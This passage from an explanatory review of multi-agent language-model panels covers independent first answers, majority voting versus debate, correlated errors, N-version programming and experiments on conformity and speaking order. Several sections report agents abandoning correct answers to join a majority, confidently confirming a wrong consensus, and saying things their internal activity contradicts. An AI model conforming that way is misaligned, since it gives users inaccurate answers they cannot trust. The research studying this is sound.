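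They also show that correlation affects which models to choose. If errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models, but if errors are correlated, a less accurate model may contribute more. In their example, four models from different families, with an average accuracy of 72%, together answer a medical question correctly. A panel of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% gets it wrong because nearly all of them make the same error. This is a single chosen example, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

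### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers tested the assumption decades before anyone built a panel of language models. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting one another. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where duplicate parts protect against failure. As *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out, hardware parts that wear out can fail independently, but this does not mean that design faults in software will.

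In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a direct test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the project with one another. To be accepted, each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version.

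Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the versions had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

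In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved versions from both universities, so the faults did not come from one university's teaching. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these mistakes. When they asked the programmers which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

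Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already supplied a model that can explain such results. As *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* summarises it, the key idea is that the demands on a program vary in difficulty. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. Two versions developed separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

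average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the probability that both would fail if failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. The same applies to the 100-question example. The average error rate is 0.3 and its variance is 0.093, so two agents are both wrong on 18.3% of questions instead of 9%. This can happen even if the agents don't communicate or share a teacher.

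Knight and Leveson acknowledge that their experiment covered one small program and that they did not know whether the result would extend to others. The experiment also does not show that N-version programming is useless, because several versions may still be more reliable than one, though by less than a calculation that assumes independence predicts. Proponents of the method criticised the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately.

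The question is current again because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce. According to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026), people have started to experiment with generating many implementations of one specification. If a single model writes them all, they have more in common than the programs written at two universities for Knight and Leveson's experiment.

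### What holding the question fixed can rescue

Philosophers have worked out which kind of independence is still possible when people share evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann ask what must be held fixed for opinions to be independent. One option, used in the usual version of Condorcet's theorem, is to hold only the correct answer fixed. Opinions are then not independent if anything else influences several voters. In the 100-question example, knowing that the correct answer is "no" does not reveal whether the question is hard, so one agent's error still makes another's more likely.

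Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore propose holding fixed the whole decision problem, meaning the correct answer together with all the common causes. Once an observer knows which kind of question the agents face, their errors are independent, but the competence assumption fails because each agent is wrong more often than right on 30 of the questions. Condorcet's theorem needs both assumptions at once, and competence holds only when averaged over all questions, in which case the errors are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the "fundamental tension between independence and competence".

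Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that a weaker theorem still holds when each voter is right with probability p on easy problems and 1 − p on hard ones, with p above one half. If most problems are easy, a larger group is more often right, and its accuracy approaches the share of easy problems. The earlier panel with accuracies of 80% and 20% meets these conditions, which is why it improved steadily towards 83.3%. Dietrich and Spiekermann warn that the steady improvement can disappear if the two accuracies are not equally far from one half. For example, with individual accuracies of 90% and 23.3%, the panel's accuracy peaks at three agents.

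Voting can protect against individual mistakes in using the evidence, but not against a fault in the evidence itself. In one of their examples, a team of doctors has to judge whether a woman is pregnant, and the only test gives a false negative. Each doctor may also misread the result or make another mistake. If the doctors decide separately, a majority vote tends to cancel these individual mistakes, so a larger team is more likely to follow the test and wrongly conclude that she isn't pregnant.

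The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a possible way past this limit, in which each doctor runs a separate test and judges by that test alone. Every new doctor then brings new evidence. Agents in a panel of language models could similarly add evidence by running their own calculations or experiments, provided those did not share a fault. Sampling the same model again, with the same prompt and no new information, is more like asking another doctor to read the same test.

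### Why the correlation has to be measured before discussion

Defenders of the independent first round can accept all of this. They reply that the answers must still be hidden, both for the part of the theory that survives and for finding out how serious the problem is.

The theoretical reason is that Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution works only if no opinion causes another. If the second doctor adopts the first doctor's conclusion, their opinions are not independent even when the test result is held fixed, because the second doctor also takes on any mistake the first made. Separate answers prevent one opinion from causing another, which is the part of independence that a designer can control directly.

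The practical reason is to measure the correlation. An experimenter gives the panel questions with known answers, records every first answer, and counts how often each pair of agents is wrong together. In the 100-question example, two agents would both be wrong on about 18 questions, compared with 9 if their errors were independent. Knight and Leveson's experiment also needed separate work. If the students had worked together, the 1,255 joint failures could have come from copied code, and the experiment would have been weak evidence on whether separately developed programs fail independently.

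Suppose instead that the second agent sees the first agent's answer. Each agent working alone is right 70% of the time, and their own errors are independent, but the second agent adopts the first one's answer on four ninths of the questions. They are then both wrong on 18.3% of questions, as in the example with hard and easy questions. The correlation is 0.44 in both cases, and a reader cannot tell from the final answers alone which case applies.

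Hiding the answers would be enough to stop agents from copying each other, but a panel whose agents find the same questions hard needs different models, different prompts or new evidence.

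## Vote on the first answers, or discuss them?

Once the agents have answered separately, the program can count their votes immediately, or it can show them one another's answers and ask them to revise. Researchers who accept a separate first round disagree about which to do next. Some would stop at the vote, because discussion takes more computation and may add nothing. Others point out that a vote discards the facts and reasoning behind the answers.

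In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue for voting on the first answers without discussion. Debates usually end in a vote, so they asked how much of a debate's success an immediate vote would have achieved alone. In their mathematical model, discussion leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged. In their experiments, the immediate vote usually did about as well as the debate or better.

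### A model of agents that count answers

In the model, an agent keeps a count for every possible answer, and the higher the count, the more likely the agent is to give that answer. With counts of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, it answers correctly with probability 3/5. Choi and colleagues call this share the agent's belief in the right answer. (Technically, the counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The agent draws a set of answer probabilities from it and then draws an answer from those, which imitates the random sampling of a language model's output.)

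In each round of debate, every agent reads all the answers from the previous round, including its own, and adds them to its counts. Suppose five agents each start with counts of 3 to 2 in favour of the correct answer. If four of them answer correctly, each agent's counts become 7 to 3 and its belief in the correct answer rises from 0.6 to 0.7. If only two answer correctly, the counts become 5 to 5 and the belief falls to 0.5.

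| Right first answers | Probability | Belief after one round | Chance that a new vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 0.8 | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 0.7 | 83.7% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 0.6 | 68.3% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.4 | 31.7% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.3 | 16.3% |

The rises and falls cancel out. Weighted by their probabilities, the beliefs in the third column average exactly 0.6. Agents with a belief of 0.6 give three right answers and two wrong ones on average, which is the ratio already in their counts, so the expected new counts are 6 to 4. The same holds for other numbers. If an agent's belief is p, its counts add up to A, and it reads n answers from agents with the same belief, then its expected new belief is

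(pA + pn) / (A + n) = p

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value, such as a gambler's fortune over a series of fair bets, which rises and falls but on average stays the same. Choi and colleagues use this idea to model debate, and conclude that debate alone does not make agents more accurate on average, however many rounds it lasts.

Voting on the same first answers does improve accuracy. The vote is right whenever at least three of the five answers are right, which happens 68.3% of the time, while a single agent is right 60% of the time both before and after discussion. If the agents debate for one round before voting, the vote is right 66.7% of the time, which is the average of the table's last column weighted by the probabilities. Debating first makes the vote slightly worse in this example because the agents have all updated on the same five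 answers, so they are more likely to be right or wrong together.

### What the model assumes

The gain from voting depends on the agents answering independently and on the right answer being the one they are most likely to give, even if they give it less than half the time. On a question with five options, a large panel will almost certainly choose the right one even if each agent picks it only 30% of the time, as long as the other 70% is spread evenly over the four wrong options. If a wrong answer is the most likely, as on the 30 hard questions in the previous section, a larger panel is more likely to choose it.

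Choi and colleagues prove a minimum success rate for the vote, but it is too low to be useful for small panels. For five agents who are each right 60% of the time, the proven minimum is only 9.5%, while the true rate is 68.3%.

The martingale result instead requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. This is true of identical agents who all read one another. It is also true of an agent that rereads only its own answers, so in this model solitary reflection is as neutral as debate. The condition can fail when each agent reads only some of the others. For panels of different agents who all read one another, Choi and colleagues prove a weaker result about the panel's pooled belief, and their proof assumes that every agent's counts have the same total.

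The assumption that matters most to the dispute is that an agent adds one to an answer's count for each agent that gave it, whatever else the message contains. In the shop example, A's message would add one to the count for "no" with or without its working (100 rises to 120 and then falls to 96). The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that the reasons agents give have no effect on other agents.

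### Five agents on seven tasks

Choi and colleagues then compared voting and debate on seven sets of questions. These covered arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and judgements about which of two texts was more helpful and less harmful. Each panel had five copies of one small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B. The agents answered separately and then debated for two, three or five rounds. In one design each agent read all the other agents' answers, in another it read only some of them, and in a third a central agent combined the answers.

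| Average accuracy | One agent | Best debate | Vote on first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, all seven tasks | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen, without arithmetic | 70.5% | 73.4% | 73.2% |
| Llama, all seven tasks | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| Llama, without arithmetic | 60.2% | 67.4% | 69.7% |

The "best debate" is the most accurate of nine versions, chosen after the results were known, so the comparison favors debate. The vote still had the higher average with both models.

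With Qwen, the vote's lead comes from a single task, arithmetic. On 100 arithmetic questions, the vote was right 99% of the time, while the best debate was right 76% of the time, less often than a single agent. Without arithmetic, two-round debate and voting are level. Two-round debate beat the vote by one to three percentage points on four sets of questions, tied on one and lost on the two mathematical ones. With Llama, the vote stays ahead even without arithmetic.

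Voting also needs only five responses per question, while two rounds of debate among the same agents need fifteen. A debate that only matches the vote therefore uses three times as many responses for no gain.

Results with stronger models were similar. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on school mathematics and the best debate 94.0%, and they tied on sentence completion. With three GPT-4 agents, the best debate was within about one percentage point of the vote on each of four tasks. All these models are now old, and the largest gap in the study came from one of the smallest models.

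To test the martingale more directly, Choi and colleagues tracked the agents' mean accuracy from round 1 to round 5 and described it as essentially flat. This is true of most tasks, but in formal logic the Qwen agents fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The tracking also seems to start after the first exchange, because the paper numbers the agents' separate answers as round 0. On arithmetic, Qwen agents averaged 81.4% alone but 54.0% in round 1. If the numbering is consistent, reading other answers for the first time lowered these agents' accuracy by 27 percentage points.

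A separate check on formal logic fits the theory better. Choi and colleagues ran the next round of debate five times from the same point and compared the average accuracy with the accuracy before that round. In six such comparisons, the two differed by at most 2.3 percentage points.

### Different roles, same model

Choi and colleagues also tried panels of agents that differed only in their prompts, all running on Qwen2.5-7B. For school mathematics, one agent was a general assistant and the others were told to act as a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. The vote scored 93.7% and the best debate scored 89.0%.

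On professional medicine questions, a panel that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 82.4% by voting and 84.2% in the best debate. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that suitable roles may help debate. The difference is five questions out of 272, which is weak evidence. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when agents come from different model families and may know different things, the case in which they would have the most to tell each other.

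### Steering the debate towards right answers

If debate is neutral because right and wrong answers influence agents equally, then giving right answers more influence should improve it. Choi and colleagues first tested this with a method that is impractical because it needs the answer key. Once an agent gives the right answer, the program fixes that answer for the rest of the debate, while agents with wrong answers can still change theirs. The best version averaged 83.6% across the seven tasks, compared with 76.9% for the vote. Debate can therefore improve accuracy considerably if agents never abandon a right answer.

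They then used the majority answer in place of the answer key. In one method, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. In the other, an agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise answers afresh. Both methods beat ordinary debate on average, but the best result, about 76.3%, was still slightly below the immediate vote. This is unsurprising, since both methods improve the debate by making it follow the vote more closely, and agents could only do better than the vote by recognising when the majority is wrong.

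### What discussion can add

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the protocol that much of this research uses, in which models first answer separately, then exchange answers and revise them. Most of the experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds.

On 100 arithmetic questions, debate was right 81.8% of the time, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for one agent. On 100 school mathematics questions, the figures were 85.0%, 81.0% and 77.0%. Debate beat voting by 12.8 percentage points in arithmetic, but by only 4 points in school mathematics, about the size of the reported uncertainty in each figure.

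Du and colleagues also report cases where every agent starts with a wrong answer and the panel ends with the right one. In one example, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download from the beginning. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes because it counted only the remaining 120 GB after the restart. Bard, a Google chatbot, answered 100 minutes. After reading Bard's response, ChatGPT worked out that the second download takes 100 minutes, which gives the correct total of 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes.

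A vote could not have returned 160, because neither agent had proposed it. The counting model has the same limit, since its agents can only add to the counts of answers that someone has already given. But ChatGPT might have found its mistake on a second attempt without reading Bard's response, and only a reflection control could rule this out.

Discussion can also help with tasks that have no single answer to vote on. Du and colleagues had agents write short biographies of computer scientists as lists of facts. When a model was unsure of a fact, its copies tended to give different versions, and during debate they often corrected or dropped the disputed item. Accuracy against reference facts rose from 66.0% for one agent to 73.8% with debate. Choi and colleagues found less benefit on another open-ended task, summarising 30 news articles, where the best agent's score barely changed from round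 to round.

### Doubts about the first debate results

Later work has questioned how much of the gains that Du and colleagues measured came from discussion. Du and colleagues compared debate with voting on their reasoning tasks but not on their factual ones, saying that the responses were hard to compare. That is a good reason for biographies but a less convincing one for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam-style test on which debate scored 71.1% and one agent 63.9%. A program could have counted the options the agents chose, and without that count, the gain might be due to having three agents rather than to their discussion.

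Choi and colleagues found another possible cause in the program that extracts the final answer from each response. The program marks a response wrong if it can't find a correct answer in the text. They had told their own agents to write the answer in a fixed format. When they instead scored Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics using Du and colleagues' method, the result reversed.

| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | One agent | Two-round debate | Vote |
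|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer format | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
| Earlier extraction method | 66.2% | 75.3% | 67.0% |

This shows that a scoring fault can make debate look eight points better than voting when it is actually five points worse. It does not prove that the original results were wrong, because Du and colleagues used a different model.

Du and colleagues found that their debates usually ended in consensus, but sometimes on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently confirmed. They described the agents as "agreeable", which may result from how developers train models to follow instructions. Prompts that made agents hold on to their own solutions for longer led to slower agreement and better final answers.

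### Small groups of people who answer first and then talk

The strongest evidence for discussion after separate answers comes from an experiment with people. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) tested 5,180 people in the audience of an event in Buenos Aires. Each person first answered eight questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Everyone then answered all eight questions alone again.

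The main analysis uses the 280 groups with complete records. The average of four group answers, which came from 20 people in total, had 49.2% less error than the average of the first answers that all 1,400 members gave before discussion. However, one group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first answers, and the advantage appeared only when the researchers combined three or more groups.

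A second chance to answer does not explain the improvement. On the four questions that people had not discussed, averaging the second answers instead of the first reduced the error by less than 3%. This comparison is roughly the human equivalent of a reflection control for language models.

Navajas and colleagues also checked whether the groups had simply found a better way to combine numbers. They applied seven rules to the members' first answers, including taking the median and following the most confident person. The groups' actual answers were more accurate than the results of any of these rules. In a second experiment with 100 students, the most popular description of how groups had reached agreement was "We shared arguments and reasoned together", with an average rating of 7.7 out of 10. These ratings are the students' own accounts, and the researchers did not analyse the conversations.

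In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, people saw one another's estimates but could not discuss them, and the group's average hardly improved. In the Buenos Aires experiment by Navajas and colleagues, members of a group also moved closer together after discussion, but their group answers were less biased than the average of their first answers. The groups also moved further apart from one another, so averaging across groups could cancel some of their errors. The average of five revised answers, each from a person in a different group, was more accurate than the average of all the first answers in the auditorium.

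The groups had no contact with one another, so this experiment supports independence between groups as well as discussion within them. A designer could imitate it by running several small, separate debates and combining their results. Copies of one model may gain less from this than strangers in an auditorium, because they have less new information to exchange. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a 2026 paper that cites research on small human groups, gives another reason for caution in its title.

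### Why similar agents settle on the first majority

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, also want agents to discuss their answers, but they argue that ordinary debate among similar agents tends to confirm whatever the majority said first. In their model, an agent reads a question and infers the idea behind it, which they call a latent concept. It then answers according to that idea. Other agents' responses change how likely each idea seems:

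weight of an idea = its weight from the question alone × P(response 1 | idea) × P(response 2 | idea) × …

Each factor is the probability that someone with that idea in mind would have written the response. Because the factors multiply, a few similar responses can outweigh an agent's initial view. Suppose an agent working alone favours the right idea over a wrong one by 3 to 1, then reads responses based on the wrong idea. Someone with the wrong idea in mind is twice as likely to write each of these responses as someone with the right idea. After one such response the odds are 3 to 2, and after two they are 3 to 4. After five they are 3 to 32, and the agent gives the right idea a probability of less than 9%.

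The agent treats the five responses as five separate pieces of evidence. If they come from copies of one model with the same false belief, they may provide little more evidence than a single response. Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that a round of debate changes the most likely idea approaches zero. They also prove that the panel's expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more agents share a misconception.

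One of their examples concerns "Take Me Home, Country Roads", a song about West Virginia. The models connected the song with West Virginia, but they all answered the question wrongly because they treated West Virginia and Virginia as the same place. None of their responses contained the distinction that would have corrected the others.

Estornell and Liu gave models eleven responses to a question and varied how many supported a chosen answer. The more responses supported it, the more likely the models were to give that answer themselves. In a separate analysis of four sets of questions, debate helped less on three of them when the first answers were more similar. The exception was arithmetic, where their measure of similarity works poorly. Similar answers in an independent first round are therefore some indication that debate is unlikely to help.

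### Changing what the agents read

Estornell and Liu propose three changes to the responses that agents see between rounds:

1. **Quality pruning** keeps the half of the responses that are most relevant to the question.
2. **Diversity pruning** then selects the responses that differ most from one another, so that many versions of one answer don't crowd out the rest.
3. **Misconception refutation** asks a model to list the errors in each remaining response and to correct them with as few changes as possible.

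The program estimates relevance and difference by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measuring the distances between embeddings. No step uses the answer key.

With six copies of GPT-3.5 and ten rounds, the combined method scored 79% on MMLU, compared with 74% for ordinary debate and 73% for one agent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 69%, 63% and 61%. Most other panels improved or stayed level. But Estornell and Liu did not compare their method with a vote on the first answers, which Choi and colleagues recommend, so their results don't show that it would do better than such a vote.

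Each change can also do harm when used alone. With only diversity pruning, six Mistral agents scored 58% on MMLU, compared with 66% for a single agent. If most agents are right, choosing the most varied responses removes right answers and keeps unusual wrong ones. The proof that diversity pruning helps assumes that at least half the agents share a misconception, and a program can't tell from the responses alone whether they do.

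Misconception refutation often did well without the other two changes. On arithmetic, six Llama-3 agents scored 49% with it alone, compared with 33% in ordinary debate and 48% with all three changes. Much of the gain on that task may therefore come from checking each response for mistakes, which is different from counting answers and can be done without a debate.

### A good argument or a popular answer

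In Choi and colleagues' model of debate, every message adds one to a count, however persuasive it is, whereas in Estornell and Liu's model a message's effect depends on how much better it fits one idea than another. Suppose an agent who favours the right idea by 3 to 1 reads one correct derivation and four wrong responses, each twice as likely under the wrong idea, as before. If the derivation is 20 times as likely under the right idea, the odds become 60 to 16, and the right idea has a probability of 79%. If the agent gives the derivation only the weight of a bare answer, a factor of two, the odds are 6 to 16 and the probability is 27%.

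*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses the martingale result alongside a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote. If one response strongly fits the right idea, expected accuracy in the next round is higher than without that response. The two theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about how agents use what they read.

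Other researchers have looked for ways to give right answers more weight without an answer key. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that expected belief rises if agents attach confidence scores to their answers and the scores tend to be higher for right ones. In the counting example, suppose three of the five first answers are right, and each right answer adds 1.2 to its count while each wrong one adds 0.8. The counts become 6.6 to 3.6, and belief rises from 0.6 to about 0.65. If the wrong answers get the higher scores instead, the counts become 5.4 to 4.4 and belief falls to about 0.55. Du and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agents reported high confidence even in facts they disagreed on, so we can't assume that confidence scores are reliable.

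*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique, so each agent assesses the debate itself as well as counting the answers. Training aims to make this assessment favour the truth, and the paper shows that when it does, belief in the correct answer tends to rise. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debate gained more when the opening round produced more correct proposals, and that real debates can depart from the martingale.

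Whether to vote or discuss depends largely on whether agents can tell a good argument from a popular answer. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* found that this ability varies with the model. In its logic puzzles, stronger agents were better at giving sound arguments and following them, while weaker agents often could not judge an argument's quality. Pressure from the majority also made agents less likely to correct mistakes independently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also distinguishes weaker models from people.

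Agreement at the end of a debate does not show whether an agent was persuaded by the arguments or went along with the majority. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined agents that gave up a correct answer to join a majority. The questions required an intermediate fact, and the models' internal activity still represented that fact after the agents changed their answers. This held in all four models when the experimenters hid or removed the agent's earlier answer, so the agent could not have read the fact back from its own text. The result suggests that some agents change what they say without losing the information that supported their first answer, though a trace in a model's activity does not prove that the model holds a belief.

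Experimenters can control what each agent reads to separate the effect of how many agents hold an answer from the effect of their reasons. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) starts agents from the same first answer and then has them reconsider it alone, after seeing only other agents' positions, or after seeing their reasoning as well. It also tests GPT-4o with plausible but wrong reasoning and with text that doesn't help solve the problem. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) splits each message into its answer and its reasoning, and makes the agent that reads it answer before writing any reasoning of its own. An agent that judges arguments well should change its answer more often in response to a sound derivation than to a bare majority or a plausible mistake.

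## Does seeing earlier answers change what agents say?

An independent first round matters only if agents would answer differently after seeing someone else's answer. Experimenters can test this by asking the same models the same questions both with earlier answers hidden and with them visible. They can also keep the answers visible and change the speaking order.

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen compared hidden and visible first answers on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the posts that human commenters disagreed about most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated in pairs and chose among five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the poster is not at fault, nobody is, everybody is, or more information is needed.

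Each pair debated under both a simultaneous and a sequential protocol, and the models explained every verdict. The prompt told the models to prioritize the correct verdict and not to change position merely to reach consensus.

### Agreement can rise or fall

| How Claude and GPT answered | Agreement in the first round |
|---|---|
| Separately | 66.1% |
| Claude first, then GPT | nearly 90% |
| GPT first, then Claude | about 40% |

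GPT agreed with Claude much more often after reading Claude's verdict, but Claude agreed with GPT much less often after reading GPT's. Showing agents earlier answers therefore doesn't always produce false agreement. Claude may have treated GPT's verdict as a position to argue against, though agreement rates alone can't show this.

Gemini behaved like GPT. It agreed with each of the other two models on about 53% of dilemmas when they answered separately, and on roughly 90% when it answered second.

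Speaking order also affected the verdicts. When GPT spoke first and Claude last in three-way debates, GPT steered more than 70% of dilemmas towards "not at fault", the verdict it strongly favoured. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

### Inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that separates a model's attachment to its own verdict from its response to other verdicts. Each possible verdict gets a score, and a higher score makes the verdict more likely:

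score = model's general preference + effect of the dilemma + α × (1 if this was the model's last verdict, otherwise 0) + γ₁ × (times the verdict appeared in earlier rounds) + γ₂ × (times it has already appeared in this round)

α measures inertia, an agent's tendency to repeat its own verdict. The two γ parameters measure conformity, and γ₂ applies only when agents speak in turn. Adding γ to a verdict's score multiplies the odds of that verdict by e^γ, the odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

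| Model | Repeating its own verdict | Verdict from an earlier round | Verdict already given this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.87 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

Suppose a model would choose "everybody is at fault" 30% of the time. If another model has just given that verdict, the probability rises to 80% for GPT and 69% for Gemini. It barely changes for Claude, at about 31%, and falls to 18% for DeepSeek, which Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested in additional debates.

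Claude probably reacted differently to different partners. Its ratio of 1.03 suggests indifference to the previous speaker, but that figure pools all of its sequential debates. If Claude had ignored GPT, the two should have agreed on about 66% of dilemmas, as they did when answering separately, but they agreed on 40%.

GPT kept its own view more often when it answered before reading Claude's. When the two answered separately, they disagreed on 339 of the 1,000 dilemmas, and GPT later changed its verdict on only 31 of those, or about one in eleven. When GPT gave its first answer after seeing Claude's, they disagreed on only about 100 dilemmas. If GPT would otherwise have disagreed as often as before, it adopted Claude's verdict in about seven out of ten of those cases.

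By contrast, an independent first round did little to preserve Claude's initial verdicts. After answering separately, Claude changed its verdict on 282 of the same 339 dilemmas.

*Silent Dissent* tests more directly whether an agent's own earlier answer anchors it. When the experimenters hid that answer, the small model Qwen3.5-4B gave in to its peers on 89% of questions, compared with 8% when the answer was visible. Two of the other three models also gave in less often when their earlier answer was visible, but the third, a Llama model, gave in more often.

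None of the Reddit dilemmas has an answer key, so these debates can measure influence but not accuracy. When GPT changes its answer to match Claude's, it may be dropping a good judgement or a bad one. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also ran each experiment only once, and they note that newer models, which reason before answering, may behave differently.

### Newer models and visible counts

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including five reasoning models. The agents recommended songs from a list of 48 that another AI system had just written, so no model could already know them. Each agent saw the titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

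For each model, one population of 1,440 agents made these choices without any information about the others. In another sixteen populations, each with 720 agents, the agents chose one after another and could see how many recommendations every song had received. Eight of these populations saw the songs in random order, and the other eight saw the most recommended songs first. The agents never saw one another's reasons.

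Visible counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. Hashemi and colleagues measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares each song's share of recommendations with its share in the separate population:

divergence = sum over all songs of p × log(p / q)

Here p is each song's share of the recommendations with visible counts, and q is its share without them. If the shares are identical, the divergence is zero. If two songs would split the recommendations equally but visible counts make the split 80 to 20, the divergence is 0.19 (using natural logarithms).

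Models without a reasoning mode diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models when titles were in random order, and 3.2 times as far when popular songs came first. Reasoning seems to reduce the influence of earlier choices without removing it. However, the two groups also differ in general ability, and Hashemi and colleagues found smaller effects in more capable models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

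Parallel populations of the same model also ended up with different favourites. For every model, when popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity among separate agents did.

Part of this effect comes from attention. An agent could recommend only the four songs it had chosen to read, so a high count could help a song by getting it read, even if it did not change any agent's opinion of the lyrics. The experiment also has no correct answer to compare the recommendations with.

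### Speaking order and accuracy

Xu and colleagues tested ten pairings of a stronger and a weaker model on 798 multiple-choice questions with known answers. The questions came from four benchmarks and covered algebra, graduate-level science and many other academic subjects. Each panel had one stronger model and two copies of the weaker one, and the stronger model spoke either before or after the copies.

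| | Stronger model last | Stronger model first |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model's answer wins a disagreement | 58.8% | 79.8% |
| Final answer is right | 66.4% | 68.8% |

Moving the stronger model to the front increased its influence by 21 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. The influence figure covers only the disagreements that one side won, about 45% of questions, so a 21-point change affects roughly nine questions in a hundred. Many of those changes must have swapped one wrong answer for another or replaced the weaker model's right answer with a wrong one.

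Average accuracy rose on all four benchmarks, and the gain was statistically significant. But across the 40 combinations of pairing and benchmark, the gain had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, larger than the average gain. The ten pairings are also less varied than they seem, because the stronger model was always either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash.

The stronger model had less influence when it spoke last, after two earlier answers, but this loss was smaller when its lead in standalone accuracy was larger. At the average lead, about 21 points, speaking first rather than last added 21 points of influence. Each further point of lead reduced this advantage by about 0.4 points. The accuracy gain did not clearly depend on the size of the lead.

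Another set of debates suggests that the stronger model loses influence partly because it is too accommodating. Xu and colleagues kept it speaking last but added a prompt that made it less agreeable. Its influence rose to 68.4% and accuracy to 68.1%, recovering most of the accuracy lost when it spoke last. Making the weaker agents more agreeable as well raised the stronger model's influence to 71.4% but lowered accuracy to 67.2%. The weaker agents sometimes had something useful to contribute, and the panel did worse when they gave way too easily.

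The better order here is the opposite of the one implied by the cascade model, which would have the least informed agent speak first. The cascade model's order assumes that later agents give earlier answers their proper weight, and two agreeing copies of the same AI model deserve little more weight than a single answer.

Earlier answers were visible in both orders, so the experiment shows only that order matters when agents can see them. It did not test what would happen if all three agents first answered simultaneously, without seeing one another's answers.

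The standalone answers show that hiding earlier answers would not have been enough by itself for these panels. At temperature 0, the two copies of the weaker model would almost always give the same answer and outvote the stronger model. An immediate vote on separate answers would therefore have been right about 41% of the time, which is the weaker model's accuracy. Both sequential debates did far better than that, and also better than the stronger model alone, which scored 62.3%. A debate after separate answers might have done better or worse than the sequential debates.

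A simultaneous first round would not remove every effect of order, because the program still has to list the answers in some order in the next prompt. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, cited by Xu and colleagues, varied the positions of independently generated answers in that prompt and found that later answers had more influence.

### Adding separate drafts

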